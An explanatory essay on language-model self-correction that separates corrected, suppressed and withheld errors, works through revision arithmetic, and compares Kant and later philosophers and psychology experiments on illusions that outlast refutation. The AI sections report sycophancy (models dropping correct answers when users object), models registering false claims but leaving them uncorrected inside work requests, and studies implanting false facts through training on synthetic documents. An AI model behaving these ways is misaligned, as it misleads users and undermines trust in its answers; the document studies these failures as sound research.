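# Self-correction in language models: corrected errors and suppressed errors

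## What it means to correct an error and what it means to suppress one

A language model is a program that continues text by repeatedly computing which words are likely to come next and adding one. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. They make mistakes and often revise their answers, either because a user objects or because the software around the model automatically prompts it to check its answer. Researchers call this *self-correction*. It is *intrinsic* when the model receives no outside information about whether its first answer was right. Such information, whether from a person, a tool or another model, is *external feedback*.

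It is easy to see that a model has changed its answer, but harder to tell whether the faulty inference behind the old answer is gone or will produce the same kind of mistake again under some conditions. Many studies of self-correction count correct answers before and after a revision, but that count alone cannot distinguish these two cases.

### A worked case

A disease affects 1% of people. A test for it comes back positive for 90% of people who have the disease and 9% of people who don't. How likely is it that someone who tests positive has the disease?

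The tempting answer is 90%. The right one is about 9.2%, and the easiest way to see why is to count heads, as Feufel, Keller and colleagues (2023), in *Boosting for insight and/or boosting for agency?*, do with the same numbers. Of 1,000 people, 10 have the disease, and 9 of those test positive. Of the 990 healthy people, about 89 test positive too. That makes roughly 98 positive results, and only 9 of them belong to people who are ill:

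(0.01 × 0.90) / (0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.09) = 0.0090 / 0.0981 ≈ 0.092

People who answer 90% confuse the chance of a positive test given the disease with the chance of the disease given a positive test, and they ignore the 1% base rate. Psychologists call this base-rate neglect. Doctors can make the same mistake. An Association for Psychological Science article reports that physicians' estimates on a similar question about mammograms ranged from 1% to 90%.

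Suppose a language model answers 90%, and the user points out that it has ignored how rare the disease is. The model replies that the user is right and gives 9.2%, with the calculation. This is only an illustration, and current models should solve this problem easily. GPT-4 handled screening problems of this kind with 93% to 94% accuracy, according to PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence exhibits human like cognitive errors in medical reasoning*. On a related task, *Who is More Bayesian* (2025) found that GPT-3.5 did worse than people and GPT-4o did better than people. The example is useful because the wrong inference produces a recognisable number.

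A *transfer test* can show whether the model has corrected the inference or just the number. It poses a new problem that invites the same wrong inference, so that copying the supplied answer does not help. For example, one could change the figures so that the disease affects 2% of people, and the test detects 80% of cases and gives a false positive for 10% of healthy people. *A New Visualization for Probabilistic Situations Containing Two Binary Events* (Binder, Krauss and Wiesner, 2020) works through this version with 10,000 women. Of these, 160 are ill and test positive, and 980 are healthy and test positive, so about 14% of the 1,140 women who test positive are ill. A model that still makes the old inference will give 80%, while one that copies its previous answer will give something near 9%.

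A stricter test of transfer also changes the subject matter. Feufel and colleagues gave 577 medical students an hour's training on medical tests. Before and after the training, they asked the students how likely it was that a poisonous mushroom was red. The share of right answers rose from 36% to 64%. Many students had evidently learned the rule and not just the medical examples, though some of the gain may be practice, since the mushroom problem was the same both times.

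One could also wait. After twenty messages about something else, the user asks the original question again. This is a *recurrence test*, and within one conversation it is less trivial than it sounds, because the old answer is still sitting in the text that the model reads. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (2026) examined problems that ten models solved until a user proposed a change and then rejected it. The rejected proposal turned up in about 60% of the new wrong answers. (That is a share of the failures, not of all conversations.)

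The recurrence test becomes much harder in a new conversation because of how language models store information. A model's *weights* are the numbers, usually billions, that it learned in training and that stay fixed while people use it. Its *context* is the text it is currently processing, which includes the conversation, any instructions from the developer, and any documents the user has pasted in. Ordinary conversation changes only the context. Some products save notes from old chats and insert them into new ones, but these notes are also part of the context. Without them, a new conversation starts from the same weights with no record of the user's objection, so whatever produced 90% the first time can produce it again.

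A final check is to object to the right answer. The user tells the model that 9.2% must be wrong, since the test catches 90% of cases. If the model goes back to 90%, its earlier agreement meant little, because it would have agreed with either claim. *Sycophancy* is shifting an answer toward what the user appears to believe or want by more than the evidence warrants. A model that never changes its answer would also pass this check, so the user needs to raise a true objection as well as a false one. The same model can hold on to wrong answers and give up correct ones. In *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?* (2026), GPT kept between 72% and 77% of its wrong answers when users challenged them, but abandoned 10% to 14% of its correct answers on questions that had no answer.

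### Corrected errors, suppressed errors and withheld corrections

A *corrected error* is a wrong inference that no longer produces wrong answers within a stated scope, including on new problems of the same kind. The scope may be one reply, one conversation, or all conversations. A *suppressed error* is a wrong inference that does not appear in the output but is still active, and returns when conditions change. If the model gives 9.2%, but three messages later, with the calculation still in the conversation, says 80% for the second disease, the error was suppressed. Philosophers discuss a related case in people, in which an illusion persists after the person knows it is false.

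People can argue pointlessly over whether an error was "corrected" if they don't specify whether they mean in one conversation or in all of them. *The Domestic Unprotected Zone* (2026) presented models with criticism of harmful text they had just written. Every model acknowledged the harm and accepted the criticism, in every case, within the session. In fresh sessions on the same day and a week later, the models produced such text at about the original rate. The study notes that a correction in one session cannot reach an independent one, so this result was close to guaranteed. The correction worked within the conversation but not across conversations, so a reader could correctly describe it as either a success or a failure.

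A relapse in a new conversation does not prove that the error was active during the old one. The user's objection is no longer in the context, so the model may simply be making the mistake afresh. An error that returns while the correction is still in the context is much better evidence of suppression.

The reverse case is a *withheld correction*, in which the model registers that something is false but does not say so. In *Knowing but Not Correcting*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 300 false claims, both on their own and inside routine work requests that discouraged unsolicited comment. GPT-5.1 corrected 289 of the claims when they appeared alone, but left 259 of those 289 (90%) uncorrected inside a work request. The lowest rate among the eight models was 19%, for Qwen3.5-Plus. Each claim was tried in up to ten different requests, and models typically failed to correct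 it within the first four, so these rates may be closer to a worst case than to an average. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) found a similar gap in several languages, and that models pushed back less against a false statement when the user attributed it to a textbook than to a friend.

Chen and colleagues call the phenomenon "correction suppression". The name is easily confused with "suppressed error", which means nearly the opposite. In correction suppression the model hides a truth it has registered, whereas a suppressed error is a mistake the model hides but is still making.

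### Ways of changing a model and of looking inside it

A user can change only a model's context, while developers can change its weights. Developers first train a model on an enormous body of text. They then train it on example dialogues and ratings of its replies so that it behaves like an assistant, a stage called *post-training*. Post-training can in principle correct an error in all conversations, but it can also teach a model to sound as if it accepts correction without correcting the error.

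Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, show that the two kinds of change behave differently. They implanted false facts in a model through instructions in the context or through further training on tens of thousands of artificial documents. Both methods led the model to use the false facts in its work. When the researchers told it to answer from common sense and first principles, the model with the instructions dropped many of the false facts, while the retrained model kept most of them, except for the most absurd. The researchers were measuring what they call *belief depth*, which is how far an implanted fact generalises, withstands challenge and resembles ordinary knowledge inside the model.

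Clearing the conversation also does not remove an error that the weights produce. *Not One Belief* (2026) took 81 trivia questions that a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, had answered wrongly twice, and asked them again in a fresh chat. The model got none of them right.

Many models write out intermediate steps, called a *chain of thought*, before the final answer. These steps become part of the context, so a mistake in one can affect everything that follows, and a correct step can help the model recover from an earlier mistake. But the chain of thought may not accurately reflect the model's computation, so the absence of visible errors doesn't prove that the model has stopped making the wrong inference.

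To look beyond a model's output, researchers examine its *activations*, the lists of numbers it computes at each layer as it processes text. A *linear probe* is a simple classifier that predicts some property of the text from these numbers. Researchers collect activations for statements labelled true or false, train the probe on them, and apply it to new statements. If the probe classifies a claim as false but the model's reply endorses the claim, that is some evidence that the model withheld a correction.

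*Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) found that probe readings drifted as a conversation went on, and that adding one closing exchange in which the model criticised its own earlier replies partly reversed the drift. A probe may therefore be detecting the role the model is playing as well as anything it could be said to believe, so readings from long conversations need careful interpretation.

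*Activation steering* intervenes where a probe only reads. Chen and colleagues averaged the difference between a model's activations when it corrected a false claim and when it went along with one. This gave them a direction d, and during each reply they added a multiple of it to the activations h at a middle layer:

h′ = h + αd

Here α sets the steering strength. Steering raised Qwen3.5-9B's correction rate from 0% to 58.2%. This is stronger evidence than a probe reading because it shows that the direction affects behaviour, not just that a probe can read it. But steering a model toward correcting people could also make it contradict true claims, so a steering study needs to test those too.

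### The arithmetic of revision

Let a be the model's accuracy on its first answers. The *damage rate* d (no relation to the direction above) is the share of right answers that become wrong on revision. The *repair rate* r is the share of wrong answers that become right. Then

new accuracy = a(1 − d) + (1 − a)r

The first term represents the right answers that the revision keeps, and the second represents the wrong answers that it fixes. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) give an equivalent formula in *Confidence v.s. Critique*. The formula describes the change in results without explaining it, and it holds for any set of questions on which someone has scored both the original and revised answers.

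Take a = 0.80, d = 0.10 and r = 0.30. Out of 100 questions the model starts with 80 right and spoils 8 of them. It starts with 20 wrong and repairs 6. It ends with 78:

0.80 × 0.90 + 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.72 + 0.06 = 0.78

So accuracy falls although the model repairs 30% of its errors. Revision breaks even when gains equal losses, (1 − a)r = ad, which rearranges to

r/d = a/(1 − a)

At 80% accuracy, the repair rate has to be four times the damage rate. Reitich (2026) points out in *Correction and Corruption* that the required ratio rises steeply, from 3 at 75% accuracy to 19 at 95%. At 95% accuracy, if the damage rate is above 1/19, or a little over 5%, even repairing every error would not make up for the damage.

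*When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) tested models that revised their answers without outside help. On school mathematics problems, Llama-3.1-8B repaired 35.0% of its errors and damaged 19.1% of its right answers, and its accuracy rose by 25.5 points. On yes-or-no reading questions, Llama-3.1-70B also repaired 35.0% of its errors and damaged only 5.4% of its right answers, but its accuracy fell by 1.1 points. The larger model lost accuracy because it started with 89% of its answers right, against 17% for the smaller one, and so had few errors to repair and many right answers to damage. To break even, it needed a repair rate about 8.4 times its damage rate, but the ratio was 6.4.

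Published figures do not always give r and d directly. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) reports changes as shares of all questions. On one set of multiple-choice reasoning problems, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 12.75% of all answers from wrong to right and 13.25% from right to wrong. Only 35% of its first answers were right, so the damage rate was 38% and the repair rate was 20%. If a study reports only accuracy before and after correction, it may be impossible to calculate the rates. Reitich gives the example of a test by Huang and colleagues in which GPT-4 fell from 191 right answers out of 200 to 183. GPT-4 could have repaired any number of its nine errors, from none to all nine.

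A model can also repair an answer without correcting the reasoning behind it. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) notes that a model that learns its answer to a four-choice question was wrong will be right a third of the time if it picks at random from the rest. Sometimes an apparent repair doesn't change the answer at all. In *The Calibration Floor*, Chen, Qu and Wang (2026) found that where scoring software often failed to read a model's answers, changes in readability accounted for more of the apparent effect of revision than changes in the answers did. Reitich stresses that repair rates are specific to a task and procedure, so a rate from one study is not a general property of the model.

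The arithmetic describes scores. To find out what happened to the inference, researchers need the other tests, and each of them leaves something open.

| Test | Cases it can tell apart | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Same question later in the conversation | An error that returns; an error that stays away | Whether the model is repeating the supplied answer |
| New numbers or a new subject | A copied answer; a corrected inference | Whether the correction outlasts the conversation |
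| Same question in a new conversation | A correction confined to one conversation; one that reaches others | Whether the error was active in the old conversation |
| False objection to the right answer | A stable correction; agreement with whoever spoke last | Whether the model resists true objections too |
| False claim on its own, then inside a task | A withheld correction; ignorance | Why the model let the claim pass |
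| Linear probe or activation steering | A falsehood the model registers; one it does not | Whether the reading reflects truth or the model's current role |

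## Philosophical accounts of illusions that survive their refutation

In a *persistent illusion*, a claim still looks true to a person who knows it is false. For example, the moon looks much larger near the horizon than overhead, even to people who have covered it in both positions with the same small coin held at arm's length. Philosophers have found such illusions in vision, mathematics, judgements of probability and metaphysics. They disagree about whether someone who has one is still, in some sense, making the mistake.

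### Kant's transcendental illusion

The most elaborate account comes from Immanuel Kant, in the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781). He begins by arguing that only a judgement can be true or false. The senses do not err, because they do not judge. An illusion is therefore something that draws a person towards a false judgement.

In an *empirical illusion*, such as an optical one, a person uses sound rules for judging objects, but imagination misleads their judgement. In a *logical illusion*, an invalid argument looks valid. For example, "If it rained, the street is wet; the street is wet; so it rained" may sound valid at first, but a listener who thinks of burst pipes sees that the conclusion does not follow. Kant claims that logical illusions come only from inattention and vanish completely once the person attends to the rule.

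A *transcendental illusion*, in Kant's sense, persists after it has been exposed. His example is the proposition that the world must have a beginning in time. He argues that nobody is entitled to assert this, but thinks it will still seem true to people who have followed his argument.

Kant's explanation starts from how people reason. He calls a thing *conditioned* if it depends on something else, as a conclusion depends on its premises. Someone who wants to understand a conclusion looks for its premises, then for whatever supports those premises, and so on. The natural goal of this search is the *unconditioned*, something that depends on nothing further. "Keep looking until you reach it" is good advice for an inquirer, but Kant thinks people unavoidably mistake this advice about how to think for a fact about the world, namely that wherever there is something conditioned, the complete series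 of its conditions also exists.

Kant calls this illusion "natural and inevitable" because the advice is part of reasoning itself, not a bad habit that a person could drop. He writes that we can no more prevent the illusion than we can prevent the sea from looking higher at the horizon than at the shore. He thinks a better example is the astronomer who cannot stop the rising moon from looking larger, "although he is not deceived by this illusion."

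The comparison with the moon illusion applies only to persistence. An astronomer can settle the moon's size by measuring it, but no measurement could settle whether the series of all past events is complete, because nobody could experience the whole series. Kant himself says that principles meant for use in experience come with a test of their correctness, which the principles behind transcendental illusions lack. A person under a transcendental illusion therefore has only the argument against it to rely on.

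### From "I think" to a simple soul

Kant examines several arguments of this kind about the soul, which he calls *paralogisms*. He describes one of them as the Achilles of the group, meaning the strongest. It runs as follows:

1. If a thing's action could not be the joint action of several things, then that thing is simple, that is, it has no parts.
2. Thinking is an action of this sort.
3. So the thing that thinks, the soul, is simple.

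The second premise has some support. Many actions are clearly joint, as when the motion of a body is the combined motion of its parts. But if a thing with parts could think, each part would hold only a piece of the thought, and only all of them together would hold the whole. If each word of a line of verse were given to a different person, nobody would have the whole line in mind. A whole thought therefore seems to require one undivided thinker.

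The soul's simplicity mattered because philosophers hoped to use it to prove that the soul is immortal. They reasoned that material things perish by breaking into parts, which a thing without parts cannot do.

Kant replies that the argument depends on the claim that many ideas can form a single thought only if the thinker is absolutely one, and that neither the meaning of the words nor experience can establish this claim. The unity of a thought made of many ideas is collective, so nothing in the concepts alone rules out that several substances acting together could produce it, as the parts of a body together produce its motion. Experience cannot establish the claim because it shows only what is so, not what *must* be so.

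Why, then, is it so convincing? The answer, according to Kant, lies in how people picture a thinker. I have no way to represent another thinking being except to put myself in its place, and when I do so I lend it my own "I". That "I" really is indivisible. I can imagine dividing a thought among several subjects, but I cannot imagine dividing the "I" that accompanies my thoughts. The reason is that the word stands for a bare "something that thinks" and contains no detail to divide. So a simple idea of the thinker gets taken for the idea of a simple thinker. (A dot on a map has no streets in it, but the town may have hundreds.)

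In a companion argument, I am conscious of having been the same person all along, so it seems that one lasting thing must have existed throughout. Kant's counterexample begins with an elastic ball that strikes another and passes on all its motion. Similarly, each thinking substance in a row could pass all its states, and its consciousness of them, to the next. The last would remember the whole history as its own, though it had existed only for the final part.

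Jonathan Bennett's *The Simplicity of the Soul* (1967) helps explain why the first argument keeps its appeal. On his reading, "the soul has no parts" expresses a truth when properly understood, but an empty one, and people are especially liable to read content into it. Someone who has grasped Kant's criticism can stop drawing the conclusion about immortality. But the "I" will be just as undivided the next time he thinks, so what led to the mistake will still be there.

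### Whether the illusion is really unavoidable

Many readers have thought that Kant contradicts himself when he claims both that people cannot avoid the conclusions of these arguments and that his criticism corrects them, since a conclusion that criticism can correct is avoidable. Michelle Grier's *Kant's Doctrine of Transcendental Illusion* (2001) collects versions of this complaint and related ones. Critics have accused Kant of exaggeration, armchair psychology, and mistaking his predecessors' doctrines for permanent features of the human mind.

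Grier answers that the charge of inconsistency conflates illusion with fallacy, which Kant kept separate. The illusion is the tendency to mistake a demand of reasoning for a fact about things. The fallacy is a bad inference that someone then makes, such as applying the concept of a simple substance where experience provides no object for it. She holds that only the illusion is inevitable. Kant's example of the undeceived astronomer supports her reading, as does his remark that even the wisest person may, after long effort, guard against actual error but never be free of the illusion. On her account the illusion is even useful, because an inquirer who proceeds as if there were a complete explanation to find will keep looking. This does no harm unless he claims to have found it.

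Some passages in Kant are harder to reconcile with Grier's reading. He defines a transcendental paralogism as one in which something constrains us to draw a formally invalid conclusion, which seems to make the inference inevitable as well as the appearance. He also predicts that people will keep falling into "momentary aberrations ever and again calling for correction." The best way to fit these passages to Grier's reading is to say that a person can avoid each particular error but cannot put an end to such errors once and for all. This is a weaker freedom from error than the astronomer has, since the astronomer presumably never goes back to thinking that the moon has grown.

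Some readers of Kant deny that the illusion is inevitable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Critique of Metaphysics* describes a traditional interpretation on which Kant was offering a method for avoiding the illusion altogether. Paul Guyer, writing in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant, Immanuel (1724–1804)* (2004), makes a narrower objection. He accepts that the search for the unconditioned explains the disputes about the world as a whole. In those disputes, one side argues that the world had a beginning because an infinite past is impossible, the other argues that the past is infinite because a beginning is impossible, and both assume a completed whole that must be one or the other. But Guyer denies that the arguments about the soul work like this. He holds that they rest on a confusion between the properties of an idea and the properties of the thing it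 represents, and that they were never inevitable illusions, because Kant destroyed their credibility for good by exposing the confusion.

Guyer is persuasive about the source of the mistake. His inference from lost credibility to no illusion is weaker, because the rising moon still looks large even though its appearance is not credible evidence of its size. To settle the matter, we would need to know whether "my mind has no parts" still looks true to people who understand why it does not follow. Kant asserts that it does and Guyer that it does not, and neither offers evidence beyond the arguments themselves. The answer may well differ from person to person.

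### Appearances that knowledge leaves in place

Baruch Spinoza noticed this pattern before Kant. In the *Ethics* (1677), he observes that when we look at the sun, we imagine it to be about two hundred feet away, and that we still imagine it as near after learning that it is more than six hundred earth diameters away. (The true figure is over eleven thousand.) In the scholium to Proposition 35 of Part II, he concludes that the error lies in not knowing the true distance and why the sun looks as it does, rather than in the imagining itself. Learning supplies that knowledge, but the image remains because it is produced by sunlight acting on the body, which learning does not change.

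Jerry Fodor used the same observation to support a claim about the structure of the mind. His example in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983) is the Müller-Lyer figure, two lines of equal length, one with arrowheads at its ends and the other with reversed arrowheads, whose fins splay outwards. The second line looks longer, even to someone who has just measured both and knows they are equal. If the processes that produce visual appearances could draw on everything that person knows, the lines would look equal, so at least some of what the person knows is unavailable to vision. Fodor calls this *informational encapsulation*. He thought it had advantages, because an animal whose expectations influenced its vision would be slow to see anything it didn't expect.

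Encapsulation explains why the lines still look unequal after someone measures them, but it does not explain Kant's cases. Fodor confined encapsulation mainly to perception and language, and held that in reasoning, anything a person knows may bear on anything else. If false appearances also persist in reasoning, they need some other explanation.

Some mathematical illusions seem to survive their refutation. The philosopher George Bealer gives an example in *A Priori Knowledge and the Scope of Philosophy* (1996). According to the principle of *naive comprehension*, for any condition there is a set of exactly the things that meet it, such as the set of red things or the set of prime numbers. The principle seems obvious, but it implies that there is a set R of all things that are not members of themselves. If R is a member of itself, it is one of the things that are not members of themselves,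 which is a contradiction. If R is not a member of itself, it belongs in R, which is also a contradiction. So R cannot exist, and the principle is false. Bealer knows this proof and does not believe the principle, but he reports that it still seems true to him.

Another example comes from probability. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, described a woman called Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright, and who as a student was deeply concerned with discrimination and social justice. They asked which was more probable: that Linda is a bank teller, or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. In one version 85% of 142 students chose the second. That cannot be right, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller:

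P(teller and feminist) = P(teller) × P(feminist, given teller) ≤ P(teller)

If there is a 5% chance that Linda is a teller, and a 90% chance that she is a feminist if she is a teller, the chance that she is both is 4.5%.

The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould wrote in *The Streak of Streaks* (1988) that he knew the right answer to the Linda problem, yet a little homunculus in his head kept jumping up and down and shouting that Linda could not just be a bank teller. If his report is accurate, it counts against Kant's claim that logical illusions disappear with attention, because the illusion persisted while Gould was attending to a very simple rule.

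Gould's homunculus, however, objects to the idea that Linda is *just* a bank teller, which nobody had proposed. "Linda is a bank teller" leaves open whether she is a feminist. The description does reasonably support the claim that, if she is a teller, she is more likely to be a feminist than not. So part of what persists may be the appearance of a related truth, which the person is apt to mistake for the falsehood. The appearance would then be false only in what the person takes it to show. Bennett's account of the simple soul has the same structure.

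### Whether a persisting appearance is a belief

In all these cases, the appearance seems to be distinct from assent to it. Bealer argues for this most directly, on the grounds that each can occur without the other. Naive comprehension seems true to him, but he does not believe it. Conversely, most people who know some mathematics have followed a long proof or trusted a textbook, and so believe theorems that seem neither true nor false to them.

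Another reason to think the appearance is not a belief is that it isn't irrational. It is normally a fault to believe both that two lines are equal and that they are unequal, yet nobody thinks it a fault to keep seeing the Müller-Lyer lines as unequal after measuring them. The appearance also has little of the influence on action that a belief has, since a carpenter who knows the figure would cut pieces of equal length to match the two lines.

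An opponent can accept all of this and still deny that there is any special state of *seeming*. In *The Philosophy of Philosophy* (2007), Timothy Williamson says that, in Bealer's own example, he finds in himself only a conscious inclination to believe naive comprehension, which he resists because he knows better. This account is simpler because everyone already accepts that people have inclinations to believe things. Bealer replies that people are inclined to believe countless things at any given moment, but hardly any of those things seem true to them at that moment. He could add that the inclination seems to be an effect of the seeming, since people are inclined to say that one line is longer because it looks longer.

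Familiar illusions are also a problem for the inclination view. A vision scientist who has looked at the Müller-Lyer figure every week for thirty years may feel no inclination to believe that the lines differ in length, even though they still look different to her. Defenders of Williamson can reply that an inclination may exist without being felt, as a glass is still fragile when wrapped in foam. This is possible, but it makes the inclination much harder to detect, and Williamson began with a report of what he could detect in himself. For vision at least, it seems better to say that the appearance is neither a belief nor an inclination. For naive comprehension, the two sides describe the same introspective evidence in different words, and it's hard to see what would decide between them.

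Others hold that the persisting appearance is a belief, and that the person has two conflicting beliefs. Spinoza sides with them. He argues later in Part II that to perceive a winged horse is already to affirm that the horse has wings, and that a person withholds belief only because other ideas exclude the horse's existence. On his view, the mind does not first entertain an idea and then decide whether to accept it. So although his sun is a standard example of appearance without error, in his system the image of the near sun would be a belief if nothing opposed it.

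The psychologist Steven Sloman's *The Empirical Case for Two Systems of Reasoning* (1996) argues that people have one system that works by similarity and association and another that applies rules. His main evidence is what he calls *simultaneous contradictory belief*, which occurs when a person settles on one answer to a problem like Linda's but still feels the force of the opposite one. If the rule had replaced the first answer, that answer should have lost its pull. The inference to two systems is shaky, because one system could weigh two considerations that point in opposite directions. Sloman also uses "belief" in a weak sense, for a feeling or conviction that a response is appropriate, even one too weak to act on. Bealer could agree that people have contradictory beliefs in that sense, since it covers what he calls seemings.

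Jake Quilty-Dunn defends a stronger version in *Believing in Perceiving* (2015). He argues that perception leads people to form beliefs automatically, so someone looking at a known illusion has both a perceptual belief that the lines differ and a considered belief that they don't. The obvious objection is that this makes everyone irrational, and the usual reply is that a person's beliefs do not form a single consistent list. David Lewis, in *Logic for Equivocators* (1982), recalls that he used to think a certain street ran roughly east to west, the railway nearby ran roughly north to south, and the two were roughly parallel. He never noticed the conflict because he used different beliefs on different occasions. This was an ordinary muddle, and no reason to deny that he had all three beliefs.

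The comparison is limited, because Lewis had to give up at least one of his three beliefs once he considered them together. A person can hold a ruler against the Müller-Lyer lines for an hour, and the lines will still look unequal. Defenders of the belief view have to say that some beliefs persist even when the person sees that they are false. The disagreement is then largely about how responsive to evidence a state must be to count as a belief.

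Tamar Gendler thinks a belief has to respond a good deal to evidence, so she introduced the term *alief* in *Alief and Belief* (2008) for states that don't. For example, visitors to the glass walkway over the Grand Canyon believe it is safe, or they would not have paid to walk on it, but many tremble and hang back at the edge. Gendler says they have an alief, an automatic cluster of a representation (a long way down), a feeling (fear) and a readiness to act (get off). She doesn't count it as a belief because it doesn't change with the evidence, as beliefs ought to. Eric Mandelbaum objects in *Against Alief* (2013) that the cluster is either a mere association, which would explain too little of what people do, or has a content that could be true or false, which would make it hard to tell from a belief.

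Whoever is right about the word, behaviour is an uncertain guide to assent. Trembling on the walkway does not show that a visitor believes the glass will break, and mistakes made in haste are similarly ambiguous. Suppose someone who understands the Linda problem gives the wrong answer when he is tired. On the belief view, his old belief guided his answer instead of the new one. On the inclination view, he gave in to an inclination he usually resists, and on Bealer's view, he relied for a moment on how things seemed. All three views predict the lapse, so experiments cannot decide among them by counting how often people slip after learning the right answer. There is good evidence that people can reject what still appears true to them, but, at least outside vision, there is not good evidence that the appearance itself contains no assent of any kind.

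### Three conditions after a refutation

For practical purposes these accounts distinguish three conditions that a person may be in after someone has shown him his mistake.

- **No false appearance.** The bad argument no longer even looks good. This is what Kant expected of logical illusions, and what Guyer thinks happened to the arguments about the soul.
- **False appearance without assent.** The claim still looks true and the person does not accept it or reason from it. Kant's astronomer is in this condition, as is Bealer when he thinks about sets.
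- **False appearance with assent.** The claim looks true and the person accepts it, whether because the refutation never convinced him or because he has lapsed for a moment.

One can also accept a falsehood that has no appearance of truth, for instance on bad authority, but that is ordinary misinformation. If a persisting appearance is itself a belief, the astronomer has assented in one respect and not in another. Someone who holds this view can still make the distinction by asking which of the two beliefs the astronomer relies on when he reasons and acts.

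The astronomer makes no wrong inference about the moon's size, openly or otherwise, so he has no suppressed error. A philosopher who disowns the claim that the soul is simple, then quietly relies on it in an argument about immortality, does have one. If asked directly whether the refuted claim is true, both will answer correctly, and so will someone who no longer experiences the illusion. Telling the three apart requires asking how the claim looks to them, which only they can report, or giving them a transfer test.

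## Experiments on people: old errors that remain after learning

Most adults know that the Earth goes around the sun, though many believed the reverse as children. Psychologists have tried to find out what happened to the earlier belief. Nearly everyone gives the right answer when asked directly, so researchers measure how long people take to answer, make them answer in a hurry, or ask about something that depends on the old belief without mentioning it.

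### True or false, as fast as possible

The psychologists Andrew Shtulman and Joshua Valcarcel published *Scientific knowledge suppresses but does not supplant earlier intuitions* in 2012. They asked 150 college students to judge 200 statements true or false, Scientific American reported. The untaught view and the scientific view agree on half the statements, such as "The moon revolves around the Earth," and conflict on the other half, such as "The sun revolves around the Earth." Students were slower and less accurate where the views conflicted. If learning science had erased the untaught view, they should have found both kinds equally easy.

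*Ghosts of Theories Past* (Shtulman and Valcarcel, 2011), an earlier report of the work, gives detailed figures for 65 students who judged 200 statements on ten subjects. On average, the students were correct on about 84% of the statements where intuition and science agree and about 63% of those where they conflict. They took roughly 3.4 seconds to judge the agreeing statements and 3.8 seconds to judge the conflicting ones, and the delay remained when the researchers counted only correct answers. The researchers used the same phrases for both kinds of statement ("Rocks are composed of matter", "Air is composed of matter") and kept their average length about equal, so the difference was not due to wording.

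The mistakes are weak evidence that an old theory survives alongside a new one. On conflicting statements about mechanics and evolution, students were right 50% and 47% of the time, about what they would have scored by guessing. Some had probably never learned the scientific theory. Since each statement had only one wrong answer, a slip or a wrong guess looks the same as a return to the childhood view.

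Delays in correct answers are better evidence, but they could also arise because unusual members of a category are harder to classify. People take longer to confirm that a penguin is a bird than that a robin is, though few ever believed that penguins were not birds. Coral is an unusual living thing and air is an unusual kind of matter, so some delay would be likely even in someone who had never had a false theory about either.

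Shtulman and Valcarcel also argue that old theories fade with time. The gap in accuracy was 19 points in subjects that children usually understand before age ten, such as fractions and germs, and 23 points in later ones, such as evolution and mechanics. They report the same pattern for speed, with a delay of 375 milliseconds in the early subjects and 507 in the late ones. However, their own subject-by-subject figures average 376 milliseconds for the early subjects and 300 for the late ones, which is the opposite order. The accuracy results therefore slightly support fading, but the response times provide no reliable support.

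*Tempering the tension between science and intuition* (Shtulman and Young, 2023) tested whether teaching removes the delay. In the experiment, 138 students judged statements about life and matter before and after a seven-minute lesson on one of the two. The lesson explained the science and rebutted the usual misconception, for example that anything you can't see or feel isn't matter. The statements after the lesson were about new things, to test whether the learning transferred. In the subject the students had studied, the accuracy gap between intuitive and counterintuitive statements fell from 10 points to 4. The delay also fell, from 138 to 101 milliseconds, but it fell just as much in the other subject, so the cause was practice with the task.

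Shtulman and Young conclude that people can learn to favour the scientific answer but cannot completely get rid of the conflict. The first claim is well supported. A seven-minute lesson is limited evidence for the second, although delays in professional scientists, who have had years of instruction, also support it.

### What counts as alive

Young children connect life with movement. They tend to say that the sun and clouds are alive and that plants are not, and they usually stop by about age ten, when they understand how organs keep a body going. Young and Shtulman (2020), in *How Children's Cognitive Reflection Shapes Their Science Understanding*, review evidence that the mistake comes back. College students who must quickly sort things into "alive" and "not alive" make the same errors as preschoolers. Patients with Alzheimer's disease make them even with plenty of time, and when asked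 what life is, they define it by movement.

Robert Goldberg and Sharon Thompson-Schill reported in 2009 that even biology professors at Yale were slower and less accurate at classifying plants as living than animals, though the difference was smaller than in undergraduates. Shtulman and Young point out that this result is limited because a biologist who studies reactions inside cells may have no more reason than anyone else to think about whether plants are alive.

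Childhood explanations return in a similar way. Lombrozo, Kelemen and Zaitchik found in 2007 that Alzheimer's patients accepted statements such as "rain exists so that plants and animals have water to drink", which healthy people of the same age rejected. Students in a hurry also tend to accept them.

The usual interpretation is that the old idea was there all along, and that haste or illness weakens whatever normally holds it back. But Alzheimer's disease destroys knowledge as well as self-control, so a patient may have formed the childhood view again rather than kept it. If she has forgotten what she learned about metabolism, she has to judge by what she can see, and things that move by themselves look alive.

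### Brain imaging of experts

If old misconceptions survive in experts, experts should have to hold them back to answer correctly. Psychologists call the ability to do this *inhibitory control*. Several groups have looked for it with functional magnetic resonance imaging, which tracks changes in blood oxygen as a rough measure of activity in each brain region.

Many people mistakenly believe that a single wire between a battery and a bulb can light the bulb. In *Differences in Brain Activation Between Novices and Experts in Science*, Masson, Potvin and colleagues (2014) showed pictures of simple circuits to physics undergraduates and to arts and humanities undergraduates who had taken no physics at high school or college. The physics students showed more activity in the inferior frontal gyrus, the middle frontal gyrus and the anterior cingulate cortex, areas at the front of the brain that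 researchers associate with inhibitory control. They also showed more activity in the angular gyrus, further back.

These "experts" were still students, but Allaire-Duquette, Brault Foisy and colleagues (2021), in *An fMRI study of scientists with a Ph.D. in physics*, scanned 25 people with doctorates while they judged 128 statements, half about physics and half about biology. In each field, half the statements covered cases where a common naive idea conflicts with the science, and the other half covered cases where the same idea gives the right answer.

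| Statements | Accuracy where the naive idea is right | Accuracy where it is wrong | Extra time where it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 96.3% | 80.6% | 639 ms |
| Biology | 89.6% | 76.4% | 273 ms |

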